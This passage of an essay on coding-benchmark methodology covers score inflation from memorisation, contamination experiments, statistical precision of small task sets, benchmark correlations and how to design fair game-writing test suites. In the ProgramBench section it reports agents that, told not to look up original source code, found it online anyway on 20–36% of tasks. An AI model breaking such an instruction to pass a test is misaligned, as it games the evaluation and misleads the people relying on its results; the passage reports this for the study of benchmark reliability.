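| Unfamiliar | 70% | 55% | 15 points |

The model had no published solutions to remember for the unfamiliar tasks, so their 15-point drop measures how much harder the change made them. If the change made the familiar tasks harder by the same amount, 15 of their 35 points have nothing to do with familiarity, and the inflation is

$$(95 - 60) - (70 - 55) = 20 \text{ points}$$

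Without its memory of published versions, the model would then have scored about 75% on the original familiar tasks. Subtracting the two original scores would have given 25 points, but that estimate is valid only if the two sets of tasks are equally hard. The difference of differences requires only that the change has the same effect on both sets.

This condition is still hard to meet, because reversing a rule might change one line of Snake but half the program in another game. The unfamiliar tasks must also be unfamiliar to the model, and the familiar ones must lose their advantage when the tester changes them. If the model can reuse most of a remembered template in the changed version, the 60% is inflated and the estimate of 20 points is too low. If the template misleads the model, for example by making the snake grow when it should shrink, the estimate is too high.

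Scores near 0% or 100% cause a different problem, because they leave a change little room to show its effect. Suppose the unfamiliar tasks were so easy that the model went from 99% to 97%. Subtracting that 2-point drop from 35 leaves 33 points for familiarity, but the failure rate tripled from 1% to 3%, so the change wasn't trivial.

One way to allow for this is to use odds, the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. The odds on the easy tasks fell from 99 to about 32, a factor of 3.1. The 60% pass rate on the changed familiar tasks corresponds to odds of 1.5. Multiplying by 3.1 gives odds of 4.6, so without familiarity the model would have scored an estimated 82% on the originals. The inflation is then 13 points instead of 33. In the first example, the same method gives 21 points, almost the same as simple subtraction, because the unfamiliar scores were in the middle of the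 range. If the two methods give very different results, the tester should choose different comparison tasks.

The result is also very uncertain because it combines four uncertain scores. With 20 attempts per cell, the 95% interval around the 20-point estimate runs from about −18 to +58. Narrowing it to ±10 points takes nearly 300 attempts per cell. Those attempts should cover many different games, since running one pair of games 300 times shows only how that pair compares.

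The LiveCodeBench figures allow a real calculation of this kind, with older problems as the familiar tasks and new wording as the change:

| Model | Loss from rewording, older problems | Loss from rewording, newer problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3 points | −1.8 points (a gain) | 14.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6 points | 6.5 points | 2.1 points |

Claude's 14.1 points look like substantial inflation, while Gemini's 2.1 are close to zero. Both figures may be too low because a remembered solution still passes after rewording, and Claude's may be further understated because its training data also cover the newer period. With only 342 problems divided between the two periods, either figure could be off by several points by chance.

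### Rebuilding whole programs from behaviour

Some benchmarks test whether a model can rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) uses 200 open-source programs, from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. An agent gets the working program and its documentation, but no internet access, and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. MirrorCode, another 2026 benchmark, uses the same approach. An early version had four programs, chosen because a human engineer could plausibly rebuild them.

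In May 2026, none of the nine models tested on *ProgramBench* passed all the tests for any program. Press (2026), who helped make the benchmark, argued that near-zero scores on new benchmarks of public code show that models don't memorise the answers. The argument holds only for complete solutions, where a score of zero can't be inflated. The best models passed about half of the individual tests on average, and memory could have contributed to that. The argument also doesn't extend to later models, which may remember more as well as program better.

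The best evidence on memory comes from an experiment in which Yang and colleagues required the agents to use a different programming language from the original. A model that relied on remembered source code should do worse, because it would have to translate that code. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 did score meaningfully lower, but the three GPT models each improved by 4.2% and the other four hardly changed.

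The Claude result fits recall, but it could also have arisen because the new rule often pushed those two models into a language they would not have picked. When free to choose, they favoured Rust and Go, the languages of many of the originals. The GPT result is weak evidence for or against recall, because the rule changed nothing for most of GPT 5.4's programs. It already wrote 79% of them in Python, and none of the originals were mainly in Python.

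The rebuilt programs also don't look like copies. Among attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median program had 1,173 lines and 3 code files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files in the original. The models examined most closely wrote 10–30% as many functions as the human programmers. The models probably didn't copy whole files in most cases, though they may still have remembered what an algorithm does or how a file format works.

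Such a test can measure recall only if the agents have no internet access, because otherwise the score could mix recall with copying. When Yang and colleagues left the internet on and only told the agents not to look up the source code, a panel of AI judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models in that experiment. Most of the flagged agents had found the original code online.

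*ProgramBench Vetted* is a revised set of 50 such tasks from Vetto, a company that builds tests for coding agents. Vetto suggests that recall might be rare because a model that read a project's code in training may still be unable to retrieve it when it sees only how the program behaves. It compares this with the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B can't say what B is. The analogy has limits, because in *E2E-SWE* three Claude models given a written specification produced code that matched the original almost completely. A specification may be a better cue than observed behaviour because it names functions and options that also occur in the code.

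### Putting the test into the training data on purpose

The comparisons so far use models that are already trained, so they can't fully separate familiarity from difficulty. Researchers who train their own models can separate the two by running a counterfactual test on a whole benchmark.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set. The test set has 5,000 competition mathematics problems with written solutions. Models trained on up to about 10 copies scored close to the uncontaminated ones, and scores rose steeply at around 100 copies.

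The gain depended entirely on the exact text. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to practically zero, even for models trained on 316 copies, so nearly the whole original score came from memorisation. But these models were too small to solve such problems unaided, so $s$ in the formula $r(a-s)$ was about zero, which leaves the most room for memory to raise the score. Memory can add much less to the score of a current model that solves most of the problems unaided.

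The amount of repetition was also very large, with 100 copies of the test problems making up about 2% of the largest model's training data. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same share would be 300 billion tokens.

Further training on fresh text weakened the effect. Uncontaminated models got better at predicting the test solutions, while heavily contaminated ones got worse. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a similar result from Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues. *How much can we forget about data contamination?* (2025) found that the benefit of contamination shrank as training on new data continued, using seven multiple-choice benchmarks and models of up to 1.6 billion parameters.

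This is reassuring about a benchmark that leaked once, early in training, but much less so about Snake, because new web data keeps adding snake games to the training set.

Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems improved the predictions of models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test, but worsened those of models trained on more, apparently because the latter lost memorised answers faster than they gained skill. By contrast, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned on varied MBPP solutions, which also seemed to help a larger model with unseen tasks. The gain from contaminated data therefore probably depends on how capable the model is and how varied the examples are.

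### Why long solutions are harder to remember

To pass from memory alone, a model has to stay on the remembered path from the first token to the last. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for most of their models, the average penalty at token $t$ of a solution, $-\log p$, followed the curve

$$L_t \approx E + A\,t^{-\alpha}$$

The constant $E$ is a risk of going wrong that never disappears. The other term shrinks as the solution goes on and the model has more of the text to continue from. Adding up the penalties gives the approximate probability of reproducing a solution of $T$ tokens:

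$$P(T) \approx \exp\left(-E(T-1) - \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\left(T^{1-\alpha} - 1\right)\right)$$

If $E$ is 0.01 and $A$ is zero, the model reproduces 37% of 100-token solutions but only about one in 22,000 1,000-token solutions. If $E$ is zero, $A$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 1.5, it reproduces 17% of 100-token solutions and 14% of 1,000-token solutions, and the probability never falls below 13.5%. With enough copies in the training data, a model can learn a text so thoroughly that extra length barely lowers its chance of reproducing it. This may have happened with the few projects that Claude models reproduced almost whole.

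The models' actual answers showed the same pattern. At 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, but by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. At low temperatures, length made little difference for heavily contaminated models. A tester who suspects memorisation can therefore run the same tasks at both temperatures. A score that falls sharply at temperature 1, especially on tasks with longer solutions, may indicate memorisation, though random sampling can also introduce errors into long programs that the model has not memorised.

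Length should matter for programs in much the same way. An MBPP solution is typically five lines long, and a model that remembers it has the whole answer. A 7,400-line project has tens of thousands of tokens, and a model that remembers half of them still has to write thousands of lines and fit everything together. The parts it recalls may also be the ones it could have written anyway. An agent that can run its code has another way to get each part right, so remembering it helps even less.

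This would explain why StarCoderBase seems to have gained almost 50 points on the MBPP tasks it had seen, while the Claude models gained between nothing and 10 points on projects they partly remembered. But the two results differ in more than length. StarCoderBase was a weak model answering without feedback, while the Claude models are among the strongest available and could test their work. The MBPP comparison also sorted tasks by what was in the training data, whereas the *E2E-SWE* comparison sorted them by what the model wrote. The mathematics experiment varied length within one model, but that model was tiny and the task wasn't programming. It is therefore plausible that inflation shrinks with length, but nobody has tested this directly on code.

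Familiarity doesn't always raise the score much on a short, well-known task. Memory helps most when the model would otherwise fail, and current models can build small games that nobody has published. If a model would write a correct snake game nine times out of ten without ever having seen one, familiarity can add at most 10 percentage points to its score, even if the model copies every line.

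## What a high average on a few tasks says about breadth

A model can score highly on a few tasks and still lack breadth, even if memory didn't raise its score. Suppose it passes all ten one-shot tests in a set, and each test asks for an arcade game such as Snake, Tetris or Space Invaders. To judge the model's breadth, a tester needs to know how precisely ten tasks measure the pass rate, which other tasks they can represent, and how much the model's ability varies between kinds of task.

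### How sure the average is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The tester wants to know the pass rate on the whole set, and the average on the sample is only an estimate of it. The usual 95% interval around that estimate is

$$\bar{s} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the share of tasks passed and $n$ is the number of tasks. With few tasks, this formula breaks down. For nine passes out of ten, it gives an interval from 71% to 109%. For ten out of ten, the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if ten tasks had settled the matter.

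In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show that both faults occur on a real benchmark of 20 questions. In their simulations, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0% and 100%. For nine passes out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98%.

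A perfect score gives a lower bound on a model's true pass rate. If that rate is $p$ and the tasks are independent, the chance of passing ten out of ten is $p^{10}$, which is 5% when $p$ is 0.74. A model with a lower pass rate would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time, so 74% is the one-sided 95% lower bound. The bound rises to 86% for 20 out of 20 and reaches 95% at 59 out of 59. These bounds apply only to tasks drawn in the same way as the ones in the test.

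Running the same ten tasks many times can remove only part of the error in the average score. Miller separates the randomness in each answer from the randomness in which questions the tester drew, and more attempts average out only the first. Suppose the model's chances of passing the possible tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One attempt at each of ten tasks then gives a standard error of 16 percentage points, and unlimited attempts at the same ten only reduce it to 9. With greedy decoding, extra attempts don't help at all, because each one produces the same program.

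### Why ten arcade games count for fewer

The 74% bound assumes that the result on one task says nothing about the result on the next. Arcade games break this assumption, because a model that can write a game loop, a keyboard handler and a collision check for one game can use them in the others. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would give the same precision:

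$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the results on two tasks from the same group. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the model always passes both or fails both. Ten arcade games with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent tasks. Adding more games hardly helps, since a hundred count as 1.98 and no number of games counts as more than 2. Treating the ten passes as 1.8 would lower the bound from 74% to roughly 20%.

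This reduction matters only if the tester wants to draw conclusions about programming in general. If the tester wants to know how well the model writes arcade games, and picked the ten at random from all arcade games, the ten games still count as ten tasks.

The 0.5 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation on two benchmarks. It was 0.74 for versions of one school mathematics problem with different details, and about 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified tasks from the same software project. Ten games would count as 1.3 tasks at a correlation of 0.74, and as 7.4 tasks at 0.04. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for arcade games, but 0.04 is probably too low, because arcade games have more in common than two unrelated bugs in one project.

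High correlations between questions can make an average much less precise. Qiu found that a small model's average on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across random draws when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten versions each of ten templates. Miller reports a similar effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

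A tester can't estimate the correlation from the ten games alone, because they all come from one group. Qiu found that for samples of 40 SWE-bench tasks from a single project, intervals based on differences between the projects in the sample almost never contained the score on the full benchmark. Testers can use other models' results to help estimate the correlation. Results from ten earlier systems predicted how much concentrating on two or more projects would widen the spread for a typical new system, with an error of about 3% or less.

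### Which tasks the average stands for

A different mix of tasks can change the pass rate far more than chance does. Suppose that 90% of the tasks in a benchmark are familiar and the model passes 98% of them, but it passes only 40% of the unfamiliar ones. Its average is

$$0.9 \times 98\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 92.2\%$$

A programmer whose own work has only 30% familiar tasks would get a pass rate of

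$$0.3 \times 98\% + 0.7 \times 40\% = 57.4\%$$

A bigger benchmark with the same mix wouldn't reveal the problem. With 10,000 independent tasks, the confidence interval around 92.2% would be only about half a point either way, but the programmer's pass rate would still be 57.4%. The gap between 98% and 40% may be partly due to differences in difficulty, so it doesn't measure score inflation, but the programmer's pass rate is the same whatever the cause.

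A tester who knows which tasks are familiar can reweight the two pass rates to fit another workload, as in the second calculation. The smaller group limits the precision of the estimate. In a benchmark of 100 tasks, the 40% comes from four passes out of ten, which has a Wilson interval from 17% to 69%. Even if the 98% is exact, the programmer's pass rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 78%.

The most widely used coding benchmarks have a very uneven mix of topics. For *PythonSaga* (Yadav, Beniwal and Singh, 2024), five postgraduate students labelled all 164 HumanEval problems and 164 random MBPP problems with the one programming concept that mattered most for solving each. They chose from a list of 38. Five elementary concepts made up 72.1% of HumanEval and 77.3% of MBPP:

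- mathematics
- control flow and conditions
- basic data structures
- variables and data types
- built-in functions

Fourteen concepts, including linked lists, trees, graphs and backtracking, were not the main concept in any problem. The students rated 84.8% of the HumanEval problems and 89.6% of the sampled MBPP problems as easy. They rated only 0.6% of the HumanEval problems and none of the sampled MBPP problems as hard.

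Giving each problem only one label probably exaggerates the gaps, since a problem labelled as mathematics may also need recursion. Yadav and colleagues then wrote a benchmark that covers the concepts about equally, and GPT-4 solved only 12.4% of its problems with one attempt at each. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 lacked breadth, because four-fifths of the new problems were of medium or high difficulty and the researchers had reworded them. The labels are better evidence than the score, because they show that a model could do very well on HumanEval without having to write a program that centres on a graph or a tree.

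SWE-bench Verified is much closer to professional work, but it is also narrow. Brand and Denain (2025) examined it for the research group Epoch AI in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* Django supplies nearly half of the tasks, and the five largest of the 12 projects supply over 80%. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks and new features only 9%. The people who checked the benchmark estimated that experienced engineers could complete about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. Half of the bug reports and requests date from 2020 or earlier.

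Brand and Denain conclude that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects. That ability is useful but much narrower than software engineering, which also includes designing systems and working out what vague requests mean.

Qiu measured a low correlation within projects, which means that two Django tasks are nearly as informative as two tasks from different projects in the benchmark. But the benchmark contains only popular Python projects, so this result can't show how a model would do on a mobile app or a private accounting system.

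The mix of projects affects the average score even within SWE-bench Verified. When Qiu picked projects with equal probability, so that Django no longer dominated, the average fell by 3 to 4 points. Adjusting for difficulty removed most of that drop.

### Equal averages, different profiles

Two models can have the same average on the same tasks and still differ greatly in breadth. Suppose a tester gives them 50 tasks, ten of each kind, with difficulty levels from 1 to 10 in each kind. The results are invented:

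| Kind of task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Classic arcade games | 80% | 100% |
| Data cleaning | 80% | 100% |
| Web forms | 80% | 100% |
| Database queries | 80% | 90% |
| Games with new rules | 80% | 10% |
| Average | 80% | 80% |

Model A passes everything up to level 8 and fails the two hardest tasks of each kind. Model B fails nearly all the games with new rules, including the easiest. A is the better choice for games with new rules, and B for difficult web forms.

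The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has a way of putting a number on this difference, by separating capability from generality. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that a model passes. Capability is the area under this curve:

$$\Psi = \int \psi(h)\,dh$$

A fully general model passes everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, so its curve is a single step down. The spread measures how far a model departs from that pattern:

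$$S = \sqrt{2\int h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}$$

Generality is 1 divided by the spread. If the ten difficulty levels cover a scale from 0 to 10, both models in the table have a capability of 8. Model A's curve is a perfect step, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. If Model B failed exactly one of the five tasks at each level, its curve is flat at 80%, its spread is 4 and its generality is 0.25. Generality doesn't require high capability, since a model that could do every easy task and nothing harder would be fully general.

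The result depends on how the tester measures difficulty. Testers often call a task hard if most other models fail it. If all the models have memorised the same classic games and struggle with new ones, this method will rate the new games hardest. Model B would then appear to pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, which looks like generality. Rating difficulty by how long the tasks take people would avoid this.

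*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, 2023) argues that developers should publish the result on every test item, along with a description of the item. Its main example is a system that identified the sex of people in photographs with 90% accuracy. The system misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Testing it only on lighter-skinned people would have raised its average accuracy without improving the system.

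Publishing individual results lets other people compare groups that the original tester never considered, such as familiar and unfamiliar tasks. But Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis that found full results in only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences. They also warn that splitting results into many small groups will produce some striking differences by chance.

The ADeLe method describes tasks by what they demand. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) defined 18 scales for abilities (such as logical reasoning), areas of knowledge, and other features that make a task harder. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. A language model rated 16,108 test questions on every scale, using written instructions that people can also follow. For each scale, the researchers then estimated each tested model's ability from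 how its success rate changed as the demand rose.

In their example, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 in four abilities, and a task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would expect the model to fail because the task needs level 4 in the second ability and the model has only level 2. Comparing the averages would lead to the opposite prediction, since the model's average level is 2.25 and the task's average demand is only 1.25.

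One of the 18 scales, atypicality, measures how unusual a task is. Zhou and colleagues included it because a model may pass a common task from memory. The usual prompt for a snake game would presumably get a very low rating, so a pass would be little evidence of ability on unusual tasks. But a language model assigns the rating based on how common the task looks, and nobody checks it against the training data.

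In tests with 15 models, predictions from the demand ratings were better than those from the alternative methods, especially on benchmarks not used to fit the predictor. This suggests that a profile is more useful than an average for predicting performance on new tasks. Zhou and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't predict which AIME problems the model will solve, and is a poor guide even to its average on other mathematics tests.

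A model with uneven ability can have a high average score and still be hard to use if its users can't predict where it will fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar.

### The case for predicting many tasks from a few

The best argument for trusting a few tasks is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models on benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They then found the weighted sum of the scores that captured the most variation between models. This sum, which resembles an overall average, accounted for nearly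 80% of the variation, and three such sums together accounted for about 97%.

Ruan and colleagues also used this pattern to predict performance on harder work. With data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from its scores on simple benchmarks. Programming ability was especially important for these predictions, which is encouraging for anyone who uses short programs as a test.

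Larger and newer collections of results show much the same thing. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If ability were very uneven, the correlation between categories should be much lower than the correlation within them.

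Epoch AI uses this pattern to combine many benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now covers 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that model $m$ will score

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

on benchmark $b$, where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation. That is partly flattering, because the same scores had been used to fit it.

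Ho and colleagues ran a separate, more convincing check on models left out of the fitting. They used each model's capability number to predict the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in human working time. The predictions explained 85% of the variation in length on a logarithmic scale.

If arcade games followed the same pattern, a tester could look up how models with similar game scores did on other work and expect about the same from a new model. This would be reasonable even if writing Snake didn't resemble writing a payroll system, as long as models good at one were usually good at the other.

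This argument shows that results on a few tasks can be evidence of ability on others, but it is weaker for a handful of games than for an index. When Ho and colleagues predicted task length from one benchmark at a time, the median share of variation explained was 62%, and predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than guessing the average. Some of these comparisons involved few models, but they suggest that much of the index's accuracy comes from combining many different tests.

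Even a correlation of 0.73 leaves much uncertainty. Treated as an ordinary correlation, it explains 53% of the variation. If models' scores on a second benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, knowing a model's first score reduces the typical error in predicting its second from 15 points to about 10.

A correlation by itself also predicts only which models do better than others, not how well any of them does. Suppose three models pass 90%, 94% and 98% of a set of arcade games, and 20%, 30% and 40% of a set of private company tasks. The correlation is perfect, but the best model still fails most of the company's tasks. To predict a model's pass rate on the company's tasks from its game score, the tester needs some models' results on both sets.

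### When the prediction fails

The high correlations come partly from comparing very different models. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks whose results span many years tend to correlate, because a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 at almost anything. Someone choosing between two current models is comparing across a much narrower range of ability. If the relation between two benchmarks stays the same but the models' scores on the first are only 30% as spread out, a correlation of 0.73 falls to about 0.31.

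Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor in benchmark scores is largely a proxy for the number of parameters. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study of 591 models in which the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with parameter count. A few tasks may therefore distinguish a large model from a small one but be little help in choosing between two models of the same size.

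If a developer trains a model specifically for one kind of task, its score on that task can rise while its other abilities stay the same. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations for the general factor in benchmark scores. Either a single underlying ability improves everything, or developers work separately on many abilities at once because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in either case, but only the first explanation gives a reason to expect good results on a task that no developer has worked on.

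The evidence is inconclusive. After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a weaker pattern, only borderline significant, that set Claude models apart. They did relatively well on agent tasks and relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents at the time. Ho and colleagues likewise found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

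In a more extreme case, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single component explained 90% of the variation on five benchmarks, yet HumanEval's correlation with MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, was only 0.04. Some of the paper's correlations may rest on as few as five models, so the 0.04 could easily be chance. Still, the result shows that a strong general factor in a set of benchmarks doesn't guarantee a strong correlation between every pair.

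Arcade games are an obvious target for training, since companies and reviewers use them to show off new models. A developer who trained on thousands of small browser games would raise the model's score on the ten-game test. Anyone who then used the old relation between game scores and other work to judge the model would overestimate its ability at that other work.

Scores on tasks that every model has memorised can correlate strongly with programming ability even though they measure recall. Larger models memorise more of their training data and are also better at programming, so a test of pure recall would rank small and large models in roughly the right order. The scores stop predicting ability when a model's training data contains unusually many or unusually few of the solutions.

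On MBPP, StarCoderBase's lead over CodeGen-NL was about five times as large on the tasks with a perfect match in its training data as on the rest, so a tester who used only the matched tasks would have greatly overestimated the lead.

If every model has memorised a task well enough to pass it, the task no longer distinguishes between them. The standing prompt may be close to this point.

A task that nearly every model passes has the same problem, whether the models remember the solution or work it out. In the formula used by Ho and colleagues, the difference in capability between models that score 98% and 99% is the same as between models that score 50% and 67% on a harder benchmark with the same slope. The one-point difference is almost impossible to detect with ten tasks. A tester would need about 2,300 independent tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about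 130 for the difference between 50% and 67%.

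## Choosing tasks and reporting the result

To claim that a model can write small browser games from a written description of the rules, a tester needs games that represent the whole range. Twenty working snake games or ten arcade classics can't support that claim. The tester should also decide how to mark the games before seeing any results.

### A suite of sixteen games

The tester starts by listing the kinds of game the claim covers, such as arcade, board, card and puzzle games. Testers can easily skip this step and test whatever comes to mind. The nine games in CorvidLabs' one-shot suite, from tic-tac-toe to Asteroids, are all famous.

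For each kind of game, the tester then does the following:

1. List about 30 well-known games and draw two at random.
2. Write a variant of each, such as the shrinking snake.
3. Invent two games, keep them private, and write a variant of each.
4. Write a reference solution and automatic tests for every version.
5. Write down what counts as a pass.
6. Run each prompt 20 times, in a new conversation each time and with the same settings.

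With four kinds, this makes 16 games, 32 prompts and 640 programs. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* gives a price of $6 per million output tokens for that model, so 640 programs of 5,000 tokens each would cost about $19. Even if the model wrote ten times as much while reasoning, they would cost around $200. The tester's time costs far more. If it takes half a day to write and check the tests for one game and its variant, the suite takes eight working days.

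Drawing games at random stops the tester from choosing favourites, but it can select games that are hard to test. Go is easy to describe, for example, but its scoring is hard to test automatically. The tester should remove such games from the list before the draw and limit the claim to the kinds of games that remain. Dropping them afterwards would introduce a hidden bias towards games that are easy to test, which may also be easier to write.

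Variants double the number of prompts, but without them the tester can't tell recall from ability on the familiar games. Invented games take the most work, because nobody else has found the gaps in their rules. A tester who publishes one also has to replace it before testing later models.

Twenty attempts per prompt is more than is needed to estimate the overall average, and adding more games would improve that estimate more. The repeats are for comparing each game with its variant. Even with twenty attempts, four games of each kind will give only a rough idea of whether the model is worse at card games than at puzzles.

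Fixing the pass rule in advance takes almost no effort. Suppose 19 of 20 snake games are playable, but in three of those the snake dies when the player makes a fast double turn. The score is 95% if the tester ignores that fault and 80% if it counts as a failure. Either rule is defensible, but a tester who chooses after seeing the results can pick whichever rule gives the preferred score. The rule should also cover what happens when a model refuses or offers a different game.

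### Checks that never run the program

At first, CorvidLabs marked programs by searching the code for features of a working game, such as a function definition, a game loop and the dimensions of the board. On chess, every model it ran through the hosting service Ollama Cloud scored 100%, and so did GPT-4.1-mini. CorvidLabs then ran the programs and typed in some moves. This exposed the chess program that crashed on its first input, another that drew the board upside down, and a checkers program that had received full marks but crashed on launch.

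Searching for code elements is an especially bad way to separate recall from ability, because a half-remembered template will contain all the expected parts whether or not they work together.

Running a program tests only what the tester makes it do. CorvidLabs' chess test entered the move e2 to e4 and checked that the program prompted for another, so a game in which bishops move like rooks could pass. People found faults like that by playing the games on the public page.

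The tic-tac-toe test was stricter. It entered squares 1, 5, 2, 8 and 3, which gives X the top row, and looked for the words "X wins". The test is fair only if the prompt specifies both the numbering and the message. A correct game that numbers its squares from 0 would fail, as would one that displays "Player X has won".

### Tests that demand something unstated

Professional benchmarks have the same fault on a much larger scale. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) asked two language models to imagine competent developers who each write a correct fix from the task description alone. The researchers flagged a task if both models judged that some of these fixes would fail the tests. On tasks that people had already reviewed, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

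It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. One Django task is to produce a date-entry form that doesn't crash when somebody submits an enormous year. The tests require the form to return exactly `0-0-0`, which the description doesn't mention.

The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks also tend to be harder, but the gap was more than 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty. To check whether the tests caused the failures, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen them and then regraded 2,186 failed fixes, and 61% passed. Some of those fixes may still be wrong, because when the researchers loosened the tests in the same way for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed too.

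The pass rates don't show how often an agent met an unstated requirement by remembering the original fix, because it could also have guessed well or followed the project's conventions. In four tasks in the validation set, both judges objected to an unstated requirement, such as an exact error message, yet at least 90% of the leading submissions met it. Those agents may have followed the same convention or remembered the same fix.

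Tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified, and these rejected 19.78% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The two faults can push a published score on this benchmark in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Writing a fair description

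A good rule from *Relic* (2026) is that a tester may hide the particular inputs but not the requirements. If a task asks for a program that reads any valid file in one format, it is fair to test the program on a file the model has never seen, but not on a file in some other format. For Snake, the tester can keep the test positions secret but must say that hitting a wall ends the game.

The description must also give any names the tests use, such as those of the functions that advance the game and return the positions, and specify the positions' format. These added details make the prompt less like an ordinary request, and the score no longer applies exactly to the one-sentence version.

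Giving away more than that can make the task easier. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) compared different amounts of help on 131 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. When GPT 5.6 Luna received only the new names that the tests and the solution share, an average of 1.2 per task, it solved 69.5%. With longer lists of up to 17.2 names per task, it solved between 70.2% and 72.5%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance. For one task, the fullest description specified which system command to run. An equivalent prompt for Snake would say to store the body as a list and remove the last cell after each step.

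Somebody other than a task's writer should compare its description with the tests before the task is used. For the *E2E-SWE* benchmark, Ding and colleagues had one AI reviewer do this without access to the original project, so that it couldn't fill gaps in the description from the code. *FeatureArc* (2026), another coding benchmark, adds two easy checks, an automatic search for names that appear in the tests but not in the description and a trial run with several models. After inspecting the failures from the trial, its makers dropped seven tasks, five of them because the tests required behaviour that nobody had specified.

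Names also cause a problem when the tester changes them to make a variant. *ALIAS* (2026) did this with 111 formal descriptions of software systems and explains that a lower score afterwards can't prove memorisation by itself, because the tests may still depend on the old names or the new names may be harder to work with. Tests that check only behaviour remove the first problem but not the second.

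### How SWE-Bench Pro aged

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety announced that its public dashboard would also use SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months later.

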